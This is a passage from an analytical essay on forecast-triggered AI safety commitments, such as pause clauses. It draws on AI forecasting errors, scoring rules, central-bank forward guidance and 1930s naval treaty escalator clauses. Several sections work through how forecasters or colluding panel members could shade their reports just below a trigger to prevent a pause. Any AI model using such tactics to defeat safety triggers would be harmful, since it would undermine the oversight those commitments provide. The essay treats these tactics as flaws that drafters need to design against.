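| When AI will solve a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | Apparently September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| Hard problems on the coding test LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 | 14% (median LEAP expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed |
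| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| Cybench, a test of hacking skill, end of 2025 | 62% (median) | 82% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% (median) | 40.7% |

The last row shows that forecasters do not always underestimate the pace of progress. A single period of fast progress also caused most of the errors, so the seven rows are weaker evidence than seven independent failures would be. Some of the tests are small. A reader of the LEAP results pointed out that the coding score of 33 percent meant five problems out of 15. Still, almost all the large errors were in the same direction, and they continued after forecasters had seen the earlier ones. The LEAP panel forecast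 the longest software task in April and May 2026, and a model had nearly reached the forecast length before the survey closed.

AI forecasters have made the same mistake. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September.

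Specialists also underestimated how much AI would accelerate research. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had thought that AI probably helped researchers too little to speed up progress much. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called the acceleration that METR found "very unexpected", even though their group, the AI Futures Project, is known for short timelines. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50 percent chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. After METR's study, they all thought this would probably happen in 2027.

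This tendency makes a trigger fire late. Suppose safeguards take 12 months to build, and the trigger is a 50 percent chance that the danger will arrive within that time. Suppose also that the hazard is constant and that the panel always expects the danger to take twice as long as it should. When the panel's median is 24 months, it reports a 29 percent chance, but the correct median is 12 months and the correct chance is 50 percent. By the time the panel reports 50 percent, its median is 12 months and the correct one is six. The chance that the danger arrives before the safeguards are ready is then

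1 − (1/2)^(12/6) = 75 percent.

The drafter could correct for this by lowering the level to 29 percent, or by asking about the next 24 months instead of 12. Either change would make the trigger fire at the right time, but only while the panel kept making the same error, and forecasters learn from their errors. Todd had often placed his forecasts halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He says he had stopped doing so by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate. If the correction were permanent, accurate forecasts like these would cause false alarms. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from a group that surveys experts on American democracy, takes a better approach by publishing the experts' median alongside a version adjusted for their known pessimism. A clause could use a similarly adjusted figure and recalculate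 the adjustment each year from the panel's recent record.

### What scoring can and cannot do

A scoring rule rewards forecasters for accuracy. It is proper if they expect their best score when they report what they believe. The most common is the Brier score, (q − x)², where q is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes the probability is p but reports q has an expected score of

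p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when q equals p. An honest report therefore gives the best expected score, but the penalty for a small lie is tiny because it is the square of the difference between q and p. A forecaster who believes the probability is 60 percent but reports 49 percent, to stay under a 50 percent trigger, loses only 0.11², or 0.0121, on average.

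If each point of Brier score is worth $10,000, the lie costs $121. Suppose the forecaster owns $1 million of the company's shares and expects a pause to reduce their value by 1 percent, or $10,000. Even if the lie has only a one-in-ten chance of preventing the pause, it is worth $1,000 on average, about eight times what it costs. Other smooth scoring rules have the same weakness, because the penalty for a sufficiently small lie is always close to zero.

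A drafter can add a bonus to make it more expensive for forecasters to lie about which side of the trigger their estimate falls on. If the trigger is 50 percent, the panel could pay a forecaster $10,000 for reporting more than 50 percent if the event happens, or for reporting 50 percent or less if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is 60 percent would then have a 60 percent chance of the bonus by being honest and a 40 percent chance by reporting 49 percent, so lying would cost another $2,000 on average. But for someone who believes it is 51 percent, lying would cost only an extra $200. Excluding anyone with a financial stake in the answer is simpler and probably works better.

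### What a median can and cannot do

Taking the median limits the damage from a biased member. Suppose nine forecasters believe the following, in percent:

42, 47, 50, 52, **55**, 58, 60, 64, 70.

The median is 55 and the mean is just over 55, so both exceed a trigger of 50 percent. If the member who believes 70 reports zero, the mean falls to 48 and the trigger doesn't fire. The median falls only to 52, because one member can move it only as far as the next value in the list.

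If the two members who believe 64 and 70 both report 49, the median falls to exactly 50 and the trigger fails, because it requires a median above 50. Neither report would look suspicious. With up to four dishonest members, the median always stays within the range of the honest members' forecasts, but it can fall to the lowest of them, here 42. Five colluding members can set it to any value. A median therefore protects well against dishonest reports when honest opinion is far from the threshold, but poorly when it is close. It also does not correct an error that all nine members share.

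### When the forecast decides the action

Scoring forecasts works only if later events show who was right, and a successful pause prevents the event that would have shown it. Suppose the probability of disaster is 60 percent if a company carries on and 10 percent if it pauses, and the company pauses whenever its one forecaster reports more than 50 percent. No report can be accurate. A report of 60 percent makes the company pause, which lowers the probability to 10 percent. A report of 10 percent lets the company carry on, which leaves the probability at 60 percent. The forecaster gets the best expected Brier score, 0.25, by reporting exactly 50 percent, which is just low enough to prevent the pause.

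The drafter can remove this circularity by asking only about the probability if the company continues, and by cancelling the score if it pauses. That creates another problem, which researchers have studied in decision markets, where traders forecast the result of each option and the decider uses the prices to choose between them. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the decider always takes the option with the best forecast, scoring rules that treat both outcomes alike, such as the Brier score, no longer make honest forecasting the best strategy, even for a single expert.

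The same happens with a trigger. Say the market puts the probability of disaster at 30 percent if the company carries on, and a trader knows that it is really 60. The market pays traders according to how much they improve the forecast. A trader who moves the price to 60 makes the company pause, which cancels the score, and earns nothing. A trader who moves it only to 49 lets the company carry on and can expect to earn

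0.30² − 0.11² = 0.0779.

The market thus rewards the trader for hiding the danger.

Yiling Chen and co-authors showed in 2011 how to restore the incentive to forecast honestly. The decider must give every option some chance of being chosen, however bad the forecast, and must divide the score for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it. In this example, the company might carry on in 5 percent of cases even when the price is above 50, and multiply the trader's reward by 20 when it does. The honest trader's expected reward is then 0.05 × 20 × 0.30², or 0.09. If the company carries on in 95 percent of cases when the price is below the trigger, a trader who stops at 49 still expects 0.0779, which is less than the honest trader expects.

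Few people would accept this for a catastrophe, because one time in 20 the company would ignore a warning it believed, only to keep its forecasters honest. With the probabilities above, this would add 2.5 percentage points to the chance of disaster each time the trigger fired. Lowering the 5 percent to 0.1 percent would greatly reduce the added risk, but the company would have to multiply rewards and penalties by 1,000. A more acceptable compromise is to score the panel on related questions that will have an answer whatever the company does, such as next quarter's benchmark results. This helps identify skilled forecasters, but it doesn't penalise them for skewing the forecast that the trigger depends on.

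### Why conditional forecasts mislead

Even when the forecaster is honest, a forecast of what will happen if the company carries on can mislead, because carrying on may be linked to other events that affect the risk. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, from FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, asked Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion in damages, with and without a US legislative pause on frontier AI training before the end of 2026. The answers were about 62 percent with the pause and 8 percent without it. The model gave such legislation only a 1.5 percent chance. It reasoned that Congress would act so quickly only after a severe shock, which would also make a disaster more likely, not that the pause itself would cause one.

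A pause can look dangerous in such forecasts even if it helps. Suppose 20 of 1,000 possible futures contain a shock, and Congress passes a pause in ten of those 20 and in none of the others. After a shock, the chance of disaster is 90 percent without a pause and 60 percent with one. In the 980 calm futures, it is 6 percent. The pause reduces the chance of disaster by a third wherever Congress passes it. But the chance of disaster is 60 percent in futures with a pause and only about 7 percent in futures without one, because nearly all the futures without a pause are calm.

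In a forecast-triggered commitment, the same effect can lead forecasters to underestimate the danger. If they must assume that a company carries on, they may imagine that it does so because new evidence was reassuring, and lower their estimates. The rewritten version of OpenAI's clause has this flaw because it requires an estimate of a rival's chance of success "assuming OpenAI keeps competing", and OpenAI is more likely to keep competing if it thinks it is winning.

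FutureSearch believes that conditional forecasts usually reflect cause and effect when one identifiable party supplies the context and will soon make a decision that is hard to reverse. It bases this on experience rather than theory, and admits that it has not fixed the problem in the pause example. Better evidence may come from *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on the game. In the institute's tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

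Until such results arrive, drafters can at least word the question so that forecasters can't infer anything about the state of the world from the decision. In OpenAI's case, the panel could estimate the rival's chance assuming that a coin toss the day after the forecast obliges OpenAI to keep competing for two years.

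## What central banks learned from forward guidance

Since 2012 several central banks have published conditions, including forecasts, under which they would consider raising interest rates. The outcomes of these promises are known, so they provide evidence that is still missing for AI safety commitments. In the four best-documented cases, from the United States, Britain, the euro area and Australia, the conditions came within reach much earlier than the bank had expected.

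### Predicting and promising

A central bank sets a very short-term interest rate, but households and firms borrow for years. The rate on a longer loan depends on the average short rate lenders expect over its life. Suppose the short rate is zero and lenders expect it to stay there for a year and then rise to 2 percent. A two-year loan will cost about 1 percent a year. If the central bank convinces lenders that it will keep the rate at zero for both years, the loan will cost almost nothing. Forward guidance therefore lets a central bank make borrowing cheaper when it cannot cut its current rate further.

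In January 2012 the US Federal Reserve said it expected exceptionally low rates until "late 2014". Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, pointed out that this could be either a forecast or a promise. They called the first kind of guidance Delphic, after the oracle at Delphi. It is a forecast of the economy and of what the bank will probably do about it. Odyssean guidance commits the bank to keeping rates low even if the economy recovers early and the bank would by then prefer to raise them, just as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens. Evans was president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and regularly attended the Federal Reserve's rate-setting meetings, but the paper still leaves open which kind of guidance "late 2014" was.

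If "late 2014" is a forecast, people have reason to save because the economy will be weak for almost three years, but if it is a promise, they have reason to spend because interest rates will stay low during the recovery. Campbell and colleagues found that when a Federal Reserve statement between 1994 and 2007 made markets expect higher rates, professional forecasters lowered their unemployment forecasts. Higher rates should raise unemployment, so the forecasters had evidently taken the statement as news that the economy was strong. *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis* (Campbell, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) attributed such responses almost entirely to Delphic guidance.

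An Odyssean promise suffers from time inconsistency. Once the recovery comes, the promise has already had its effect, and the bank would rather focus on controlling inflation. As Campbell and colleagues put it, the bank has no rope to hold it to its promise, only its reputation. They also found that from 1996 to 2007 the rate that markets expected a year ahead typically differed by only 0.09 percentage points from the rate a simple rule would have given. An outsider can't tell whether a bank that predictable is keeping a promise or doing what it wants, because the two lead to different actions only when the bank would like to break its promise.

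The same distinction applies to AI companies. Anthropic's statement to investors that it "may imminently meet" its AI research threshold was Delphic, because it predicted a finding and promised no action. OpenAI's clause about assisting a rival was Odyssean. A safety policy that describes what a company expects to do is Delphic even if the company calls it a commitment, so nobody can accuse the company of breaking it.

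### Unemployment thresholds in the United States and Britain

In its 12 December statement, the Federal Reserve (2012) replaced the dates in its guidance with conditions. It expected to keep its rate between 0 and 0.25 percent at least as long as unemployment remained above 6.5 percent, its projection of inflation one to two years ahead was no higher than 2.5 percent, and longer-term inflation expectations remained well anchored. The unemployment condition depended on the observed rate, while the inflation condition depended on the policymakers' own forecast. Evans had proposed a similar rule in 2011, with limits of 7 percent for unemployment and 3 percent for inflation.

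Unemployment was 7.7 percent in November 2012, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee*. The Federal Reserve described its thresholds as consistent with its earlier guidance, which ran to mid-2015, so it apparently expected unemployment to take about two and a half years to reach 6.5 percent. Unemployment reached that level in 17 months, in April 2014. The Federal Reserve had dropped the thresholds in March, when unemployment was 6.7 percent, and said it would consider a wide range of information instead. The inflation condition was never triggered.

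The policymakers were much better at forecasting their own behaviour. In December 2012, 14 of the Federal Reserve's 19 policymakers projected that its interest rate would still be near zero at the end of 2014, and only one projected this for the end of 2015. The first increase came in December 2015, when unemployment was 5 percent. Unemployment had fallen partly because people had stopped looking for work, so unemployment of 6.5 percent meant a weaker recovery than the Federal Reserve had assumed. An automatic rule would have raised rates some 20 months before the policymakers thought it wise, but the words "at least as long as" allowed them to wait.

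The Bank of England made a similar promise in August 2013. Its Monetary Policy Committee, which has nine members, intended not to raise its rate from 0.5 percent at least until unemployment had fallen to 7 percent. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) lists three "knockouts", any of which would end the promise early:

- The committee thought it more likely than not that inflation 18 to 24 months ahead would be 2.5 percent or higher.
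- Medium-term inflation expectations were no longer sufficiently well anchored.
- A separate committee judged that low rates posed a significant threat to financial stability which regulators could not otherwise contain.

The inflation knockout is a complete forecast trigger, with an event, a period and a probability level of 50 percent. Members were to average the probabilities for the first and last quarters of the period, so 44 and 54 percent, which average 49, would have left the promise in force. Each member made his own assessment, so one could treat the promise as void while the others still considered themselves bound.

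The Bank of England recognised a flaw in using its own forecast. It chose the 7 percent threshold using its staff's estimate that wages and prices would begin to rise faster if unemployment fell below around 6.5 percent. If the true figure had been 7.5 percent, inflation would have built up well before unemployment reached the threshold. The inflation forecast was supposed to warn of this, but it used the same estimate and so would also have been wrong. The Bank called this protection "only partial", so it added the knockout on inflation expectations, which uses surveys and market prices from outside the Bank. In December, *Forward guidance by the Monetary Policy Committee* (2013) provided another outside check by comparing the Bank's conditions with the forecast of the OBR, the government's independent budget forecaster.

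Unemployment was 7.8 percent in the three months to May 2013, and the Bank's projections implied that it would probably not reach the 7 percent threshold until the second half of 2016. City A.M.'s *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016* reported that reaching it would take about 750,000 more jobs. The rate was down to 7.1 percent by the three months to November 2013 and fell below 7 percent in the three months to February 2014, about two and a half years earlier than projected. The Bank had expected firms to meet rising demand by getting more output from their existing staff, but productivity stayed weak and they hired people instead.

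The Bank replaced the guidance in February 2014 (Economics Online, *Forward guidance*). By then it could hardly tell whether unemployment had reached the threshold, because the official survey has a margin of error of about 0.3 points. This uncertainty mattered little because the Bank had called 7 percent a "threshold" and not a "trigger", meaning that reaching it would lead only to a reassessment. The false alarm was therefore harmless, and the Bank did not raise its rate above 0.5 percent until August 2018.

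### The European Central Bank waits for its own forecast

The European Central Bank (ECB) relied more heavily on forecasts. In July 2021 its Governing Council said it expected to keep rates at or below their present levels until it saw inflation reaching 2 percent "well ahead of the end" of its projection horizon and durably for the rest of the horizon. It also had to judge that underlying inflation, which excludes the most volatile prices, had made enough progress to be consistent with inflation stabilising at 2 percent.

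At the press conference reproduced in the ECB's *Monetary policy statement* (2021), ECB president Christine Lagarde explained that "well ahead" meant roughly the midpoint of the forecast horizon, which then ran to the end of 2023. She said that the staff's forecast and the Council's judgment would together determine whether the condition was met. The ECB thus wrote the forecast, interpreted the condition and decided whether it was met.

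The wording deliberately set a high standard of proof. BusinessLIVE's *ECB revises forward guidance in line with strategy change* (2021) noted that even an inflation forecast of 2 percent at the end of the horizon would no longer oblige the ECB to tighten, and that its forecast for 2023 was only 1.4 percent. Lagarde said that none of the Council's members wanted to tighten prematurely. ForexLive's *ECB releases the account of its July monetary policy meeting* (2021) reproduces an argument that the ECB could strengthen its guidance further by using realised inflation instead of expected inflation. Inflation passed 2 percent that month, so a simple condition of that kind would have released the ECB from its commitment almost immediately.

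In mid-December 2021 the latest inflation figure was 4.9 percent. But ECB staff forecast inflation of 1.8 percent for both 2023 and 2024, 0.2 points too low to meet the condition for raising rates. Russia then invaded Ukraine and energy prices soared, which nobody could have included in the December forecast. In June 2022 the ECB declared its conditions met. It said it intended to raise rates by a quarter of a point in July, but it raised them by half a point and stopped giving guidance about future rates. Inflation in 2023 averaged 5.4 percent, four points above the forecast used for the original promise.

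The forecast trigger here fired almost a year later than a simple event trigger would have, although forecast triggers are supposed to fire earlier. The delay occurred because the forecasters expected each rise in inflation to be temporary. A safety commitment can be delayed in the same way if its forecasters treat each sign of danger as temporary.

### Australia's "2024"

In March 2020 the Reserve Bank of Australia said it would not raise its interest rate until it was making progress towards full employment and was confident that inflation would be sustainably between 2 and 3 percent. Later that year it decided to give more weight to actual inflation than to forecasts. By February 2021 the condition required actual inflation to be sustainably within that range, and the bank's Board added that it did not expect this "until 2024 at the earliest". The date was only a forecast, and the Board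 would still have to judge whether inflation was within the range "sustainably".

Few people remembered the condition, and the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance*, published in November 2022, traces how the date overshadowed it. In July 2021 the bank softened its wording to a "central scenario" in which the condition would not be met before 2024. In November 2021, after inflation came in higher than expected, the bank removed the date from its regular statement and said it was "prepared to be patient". It removed those words too in April 2022 and raised the rate on 3 May, almost 20 months before 2024 began.

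The bank had kept its promise, because it judged that the condition had been met. Many Australians still thought it had broken a promise, and the review acknowledges "considerable reputational damage". Nearly 45 percent of new housing loans in late 2021 had fixed rates, but borrowers with variable rates were exposed to the increases. CEDA's *The curious case of RBA forward guidance* (2022) reports that attacks on the bank's credibility added weight to calls for an independent review of the whole institution, which the government commissioned in July 2022.

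In its own review, the bank was unusually frank about the causes. During 2021 the Board considered describing the uncertainty more fully, but feared that this would muddy the message and weaken its effect. It did not say publicly what it would do if the economy recovered faster than expected. It had also promised to hold the yield on three-year government bonds near its own rate, and any change to the date would have undermined that promise. A drafter who links two commitments therefore makes both harder to correct.

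Adding detail to its guidance did not help the Reserve Bank of Australia. In March 2021 its governor explained that inflation would probably be sustainable only if wages were growing by more than 3 percent a year. Commentators began to treat the figure as a target, and some thought the bank acted late because it was waiting for the wage data. The bank concluded that it should have stated a condition about inflation only, with a vaguer date or a shorter horizon. It contrasts this experience with its bond purchases, which it announced in short phases and wound down smoothly. Before each decision on those purchases, it explained what it would consider.

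### An error that every bank made

The Australian review also records when other central banks expected their first increase after the pandemic. The table compares these expectations with what happened.

| Central bank | Expected first increase | Expectation dates from | Actual first increase | Early by at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve (median policymaker) | After 2023 | Early 2021 | March 2022 | 21 months |
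| Bank of Canada | 2023 | October 2020 | March 2022 | 9 months |
| Sweden's Riksbank | 2024 | February 2022 | April 2022 | 20 months |
| Reserve Bank of Australia | 2024 or later | February 2021 | May 2022 | 19 months |
| ECB | Not in 2022 | Late 2021 | July 2022 | 5 months |

Less than three months before it raised interest rates, Sweden's central bank was still forecasting that it would wait until 2024. All five banks employed skilled forecasters and published their reasoning, but all five were wrong in the same direction because they used similar models and faced the same shocks. A panel of AI forecasters who read the same benchmark results and talk to the same researchers could fail in the same way.

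The banks' usual remedy has been to publish scenarios. The Reserve Bank of Australia now intends to prepare for a range of scenarios when it gives strong guidance. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, recommended in a 2024 review that the Bank of England publish alternative scenarios alongside its main forecast. A company applying this to a safety commitment would state in advance what it will do if the danger arrives in half the expected time.

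### Lohmann's costly escape

A central bank needs some way out of its promises, or it will eventually have to keep a harmful one, but if it can leave without consequence, it has promised nothing. The political economist Susanne Lohmann examined this problem in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). In her model, a government is tempted to boost employment with surprise inflation, so it appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. Average inflation falls, but the banker does too little when a shock hits the economy. The government therefore keeps the right to dismiss the banker, though using that right leaves the government worse off by an amount c.

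A simplified version shows when departing pays. Suppose that the government would like a response of size z to a shock of size z, that the banker would choose half of that, and that the loss is the square of the gap between the government's preferred response and the actual response x. Overriding the banker closes the gap but costs c, so it pays if

(z − x)² > c.

Let c be 1. After a shock of 1, the banker responds with 0.5. The loss is 0.25, and the government leaves the banker alone. After a shock of 3, the banker would like to respond with 1.5, but the loss would be 2.25 and the government would override the decision. The banker foresees this and responds with 2, which brings the loss down to exactly 1, so the government no longer gains by overriding. After a shock of 10, the banker responds with 9. The response rises from half of a small shock to nine-tenths of a very large one. Debelle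 and Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*, likewise summarise Lohmann's rule as the central bank responding proportionately more strongly to large shocks than to small ones. The government never has to override the banker, because the threat of it is enough to change the banker's response.

If c is zero, the government gets its preferred response every time. People know that it will give in to temptation, so they expect inflation and get it. If c is prohibitively high, the banker does only half of what is needed even after a shock of 10, and the loss is 25. The best value of c is between these extremes, high enough to keep the government from giving in to ordinary temptation but low enough that it will still override the banker in an emergency.

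How hard a commitment should be to escape depends on how strong the temptation to break it is and how variable the shocks are. Athey and Atkeson found that a policymaker with private information, which an AI developer also has, should have less discretion the stronger the temptation, and none if the temptation is severe enough. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts (1998), in *The trade off between central bank independence and conservativeness*, found that more variable shocks call for a weaker commitment, because the need to respond to them is greater. Someone who drafts a commitment for AI faces both a strong temptation and a very uncertain future, so neither result settles how hard the commitment should be to escape.

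The model can still rule out bad choices. Suppose a company normally loses 4 units by pausing, but would lose 40 if a reckless rival were about to overtake it. With no penalty for departing from its commitment, the company departs in both cases. With a penalty of 100 it pauses in both, and with a penalty of 10 it pauses in the ordinary case and departs in the emergency. In the escape clause METR proposed in 2023, the penalty is embarrassment, since the developer must admit that its work is no longer safe.

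This sorting works only if the company gains most from departing from its commitment when society would want it to depart. If a pause costs 40 merely because the company's sales have grown tenfold, the company will accept a charge of 10 and depart for the wrong reason. The charge would have to grow with the company, which may not happen if the charge is embarrassment.

Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, studied governments that promise a fixed exchange rate but may devalue at a cost. He argued that the cost must fall on the person who decides. If the whole country bears it, devaluing becomes less attractive to everyone, and the gap between what the policymaker wants and what the public needs remains. His example of a suitable penalty is a cut in the policymaker's pay, with the money going to the public budget. Similarly, a fine that shareholders bear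 may have little effect on an executive.

The other difficulty is that expectations can defeat even a well-chosen cost. In Obstfeld's model the government devalues if

m(φ + k + u)² > c.

Here φ is the devaluation that workers expect, k is a lasting shortfall in employment, u is the latest shock, and m measures how much the government gains from being free to respond. If m and k are 1, c is 9, and workers expect no devaluation, the government devalues only after a shock greater than 2. If workers expect a devaluation of 1, they demand higher wages in advance, employment falls, and the government devalues after any shock greater than 1. Doubt about the promise makes breaking it more attractive, which may justify the doubt. Obstfeld shows that the same value of c can support either a good outcome or one far worse than a permanently fixed rate. A pause has the same weakness. If rivals expect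 a company to abandon its pause, they will keep racing, which makes the pause more damaging to the company and the company more likely to abandon it.

### What carries over to AI

Central banks make forecasts often and learn the outcomes within a few years, but they get less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. A bank that forecasts inflation two years ahead every quarter makes 40 forecasts in a decade, but consecutive forecasts cover mostly the same events, so they amount to only about five separate tests. A forecast of an AI catastrophe cannot be tested until it is too late. Drafters can therefore copy the banks' frequent publication only for related questions that can be answered sooner, such as how fast a company's research will be moving in six months.

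A central bank's promise lowers borrowing costs only while investors believe it, so the bank loses the benefit as soon as they stop. When the Reserve Bank of Australia announced its measures in March 2020, the three-year bond yield fell by 0.24 percentage points the same day. By early 2021, traders had begun to bet on a rate increase before 2024. Later that year they pushed the yield above the bank's target, and the Board abandoned the target. Lost credibility can also hurt a central bank later, because it will need to be believed in the next recession.

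An AI company is in a different position because it has already had many of the benefits of its promise by the time anyone doubts it. It may also face the decisive trigger only once, in which case it would not need to protect its reputation for a next time. No widely traded price measures whether people believe a company will pause. Its share price is a poor substitute because investors might welcome a broken promise, although Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its pause. A prediction market on whether the company will keep its promise would be a better measure, if enough people traded in it.

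Market discipline also doesn't reliably distinguish kept commitments from broken ones. The Reserve Bank of Australia faced anger over an inaccurate date even though it had followed its condition, while the Federal Reserve faced little for abandoning its thresholds. An AI company that publishes an expected date for a danger could face the same anger if it acts before that date, so it may prefer to wait. It would do better to publish the condition prominently and revise the date at fixed intervals.

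The practice of letting the bound party write the forecast has already spread from central banking to safety commitments, but without the same protections. Outside economists have nearly all the data that a central bank has, publish rival forecasts, and can show within two years who was right. Anthropic based its November finding on unpublished expectations about future models. If a company must supply the forecast itself, a drafter can at least add a second condition, as the Bank of England did, that uses outsiders' estimates and is enough by itself to release or bind the company.

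The central banks' preference for waiting is the part of their approach least suited to safety commitments. In 2021 they worried more about raising rates too early than too late, which is why the ECB wanted inflation to be "durably" at its target and Australia wanted it there "sustainably". Anthropic's threshold contains a similar requirement, that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The banks could wait because they could raise rates quickly once they were behind. Australia raised its rate from 0.1 to 3.1 percent between May and December 2022, and inflation came down again, although it had hurt people in the meantime. But if a company plans to begin building safeguards 12 months before it expects a danger, and the danger arrives 20 months earlier than forecast, as Australia's first rate rise did, the company will begin eight months after the danger has arrived.

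## Treaty clauses that fire on a judgment about the future

A central bank can make and reinterpret a promise on its own, but governments that sign a treaty have to agree beforehand, often with rivals they distrust, whose judgment will count. Under the naval treaties of the 1930s, each government judged for itself. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a single participant could start the process. Under world trade rules, outside judges can review a government's forecast.

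### The escalator clauses

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the total tonnage of British, American and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Article 21 (reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) was the first "escalator" clause. Because France and Italy stayed outside the limits, it allowed a party to exceed its own limit if its security needs were "in the opinion of that Party materially affected" by an outsider's new ships. The party had to state the increase it wanted and its reasons, and the others could then make a proportionate increase. It did not have to produce evidence or wait, and nobody could overrule it.

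Japan walked out of the talks on a successor treaty, which Britain, the United States and France signed in March 1936. The new treaty limited the size of each ship instead of the total tonnage, and capped battleships at 35,000 tons. Its escalator clause, Article 25 in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, applied if an outside power authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke the limits. A party could then depart from the limits as far as it considered necessary, after notifying the others, consulting them and waiting three months. The drafters had replaced a judgment about security with a fact about a ship, and left only the size of the response to each party's judgment. The clause could also take effect early, because a government authorises a battleship years before the ship is ready to fight.

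Article 26 covered any other change of circumstances that, in a party's opinion, materially affected its security. The party did not have to prove a threat. It could depart from the building programme it had announced for that year, for example by building more ships, but each ship still had to stay within the size limit.

The treaty limited guns to 14 inches, but a separate trigger would raise the limit to 16 if any party to the earlier Washington treaty failed to accept 14 by 1 April 1937. Britain planned to press Japan to accept, according to a telegram published by the US State Department, but Japan did not, and the limit rose. Silence had the same effect as refusal, so nobody needed to know which guns Japan was making. Article 25 had no such rule, and in 1938 the treaty's parties had to decide what Japan's silence about its ships meant.

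### Asking Japan in 1938

The treaty required its parties to tell one another the size and guns of each new ship at least four months before laying the keel. Japan had no such duty and worked hard to conceal its ships, so Western governments relied mainly on their naval attachés in Tokyo for information. According to an essay on the naval history site NavWeaps, the American attaché wrote in 1936 that Japan had designs for ships of 45,000 to 55,000 tons. In January 1938 his successor reported that Japan was building two battleships of considerably more than 35,000 tons.

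On 5 February Britain, the United States and France asked Japan for information and assurances. Time reported that they had heard of 46,000-ton ships. Japan refused on 12 February, the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told the House of Commons two days later (Hansard, 1938). According to *Details Refused*, in New Zealand's newspaper archive Papers Past, Japan replied that a country with a smaller navy could not risk disclosing its plans. It also saw no logic in inferring from its silence that it was building oversized ships.

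The objection has some force. Suppose an observer already thought it 70 percent likely that Japan was building such ships. Say that Japan would refuse to answer 95 percent of the time if it was building them, and 60 percent of the time if it was not, since it valued secrecy and resented the question. After the refusal, the probability is

(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 79 percent.

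The refusal adds only nine percentage points. If an innocent Japan would have refused 10 percent of the time, the same refusal would raise the probability to 96 percent. Silence is strong evidence against a party only if that party would normally have answered if innocent. An AI company may have commercial reasons for withholding test results from outsiders, so a drafter who wants silence to count against the company should say so in the clause.

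Japan's ambassador in London privately asked what assurances would be enough. According to *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*, a report by the American diplomat in London, the Foreign Office wanted Japan to state that it had not built, was not building and did not intend to build ships outside the limits while the treaty lasted. Japan would also have to give maximum tonnages and gun sizes, and warn of any change. Japan could not have given the first assurance honestly, because it had laid the keel of the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built, on 4 November 1937 (Weapons and Warfare, *Yamato 1941 Part I*, 2020).

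The three governments had much the same evidence but applied different standards of proof. France said it could not establish with certainty that Japan was building such ships. It also feared what would follow in Europe, where Germany and the Soviet Union had accepted the limits. In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (Hull, 1938), a telegram that President Roosevelt initialled, US secretary of state Cordell Hull admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship and that using Article 25 was open to serious objection. He argued instead that Japan's refusal to give information affected American security. Article 26 covered that sort of reason, but Hull wanted the freedom from size limits that Article 25 offered.

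Britain solved the problem by treating the refusal as proof of the reports about Japan. In its formal notice, reported in Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, Britain said it had "no alternative but to regard them as being substantially correct". The United States gave a similar reason. France declined to invoke the clause unless another European power exceeded 35,000 tons. The clause was supposed to depend on an event, but the parties could not observe that event, so they again had to rely on judgment. Each party also decided for itself, so nobody could reject Hull's reasoning or make France accept Britain's.

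On 30 June 1938 the three governments signed a protocol raising the limit to 45,000 tons (US State Department, *Protocol signed June 30, 1938*). Britain had not wanted to go above 42,500.

### Right about the limit, wrong about the ships

The suspicion was correct, but the estimates were far too low. The table combines figures from the NavWeaps essay with those in *Japan intended to launch two battleships in 1941* (2024), which draws on US naval archives.

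| Estimate or limit | Tons | Largest guns |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty limit before June 1938 | 35,000 | 16 inches |
| Soviet attaché, before the war | Barely over 35,000 | 16 inches |
| British, French and German attachés, before the war | 45,000 | 16 inches |
| Italian attaché, before the war | 46,000, perhaps 50,000 | 16 inches |
| New limit, June 1938 | 45,000 | 16 inches |
| US attaché, November 1941 | 40,000 | 16 inches |
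| US naval intelligence, October 1942 | 35,000 | 16 inches |
| US experts using an aerial photograph, February 1944 | At least 60,000 | 18 inches |
| Japan's actual ships | 62,315 | 18.1 inches |

Most attachés thought the ships exceeded the old limit by about 10,000 tons, but the actual excess was more than 27,000. American estimates then became less accurate for several years, partly because Japan gave the guns a false name that implied a calibre of 16 inches. Experts worked out the right size in 1944, but then argued that a ship that large would be impractical.

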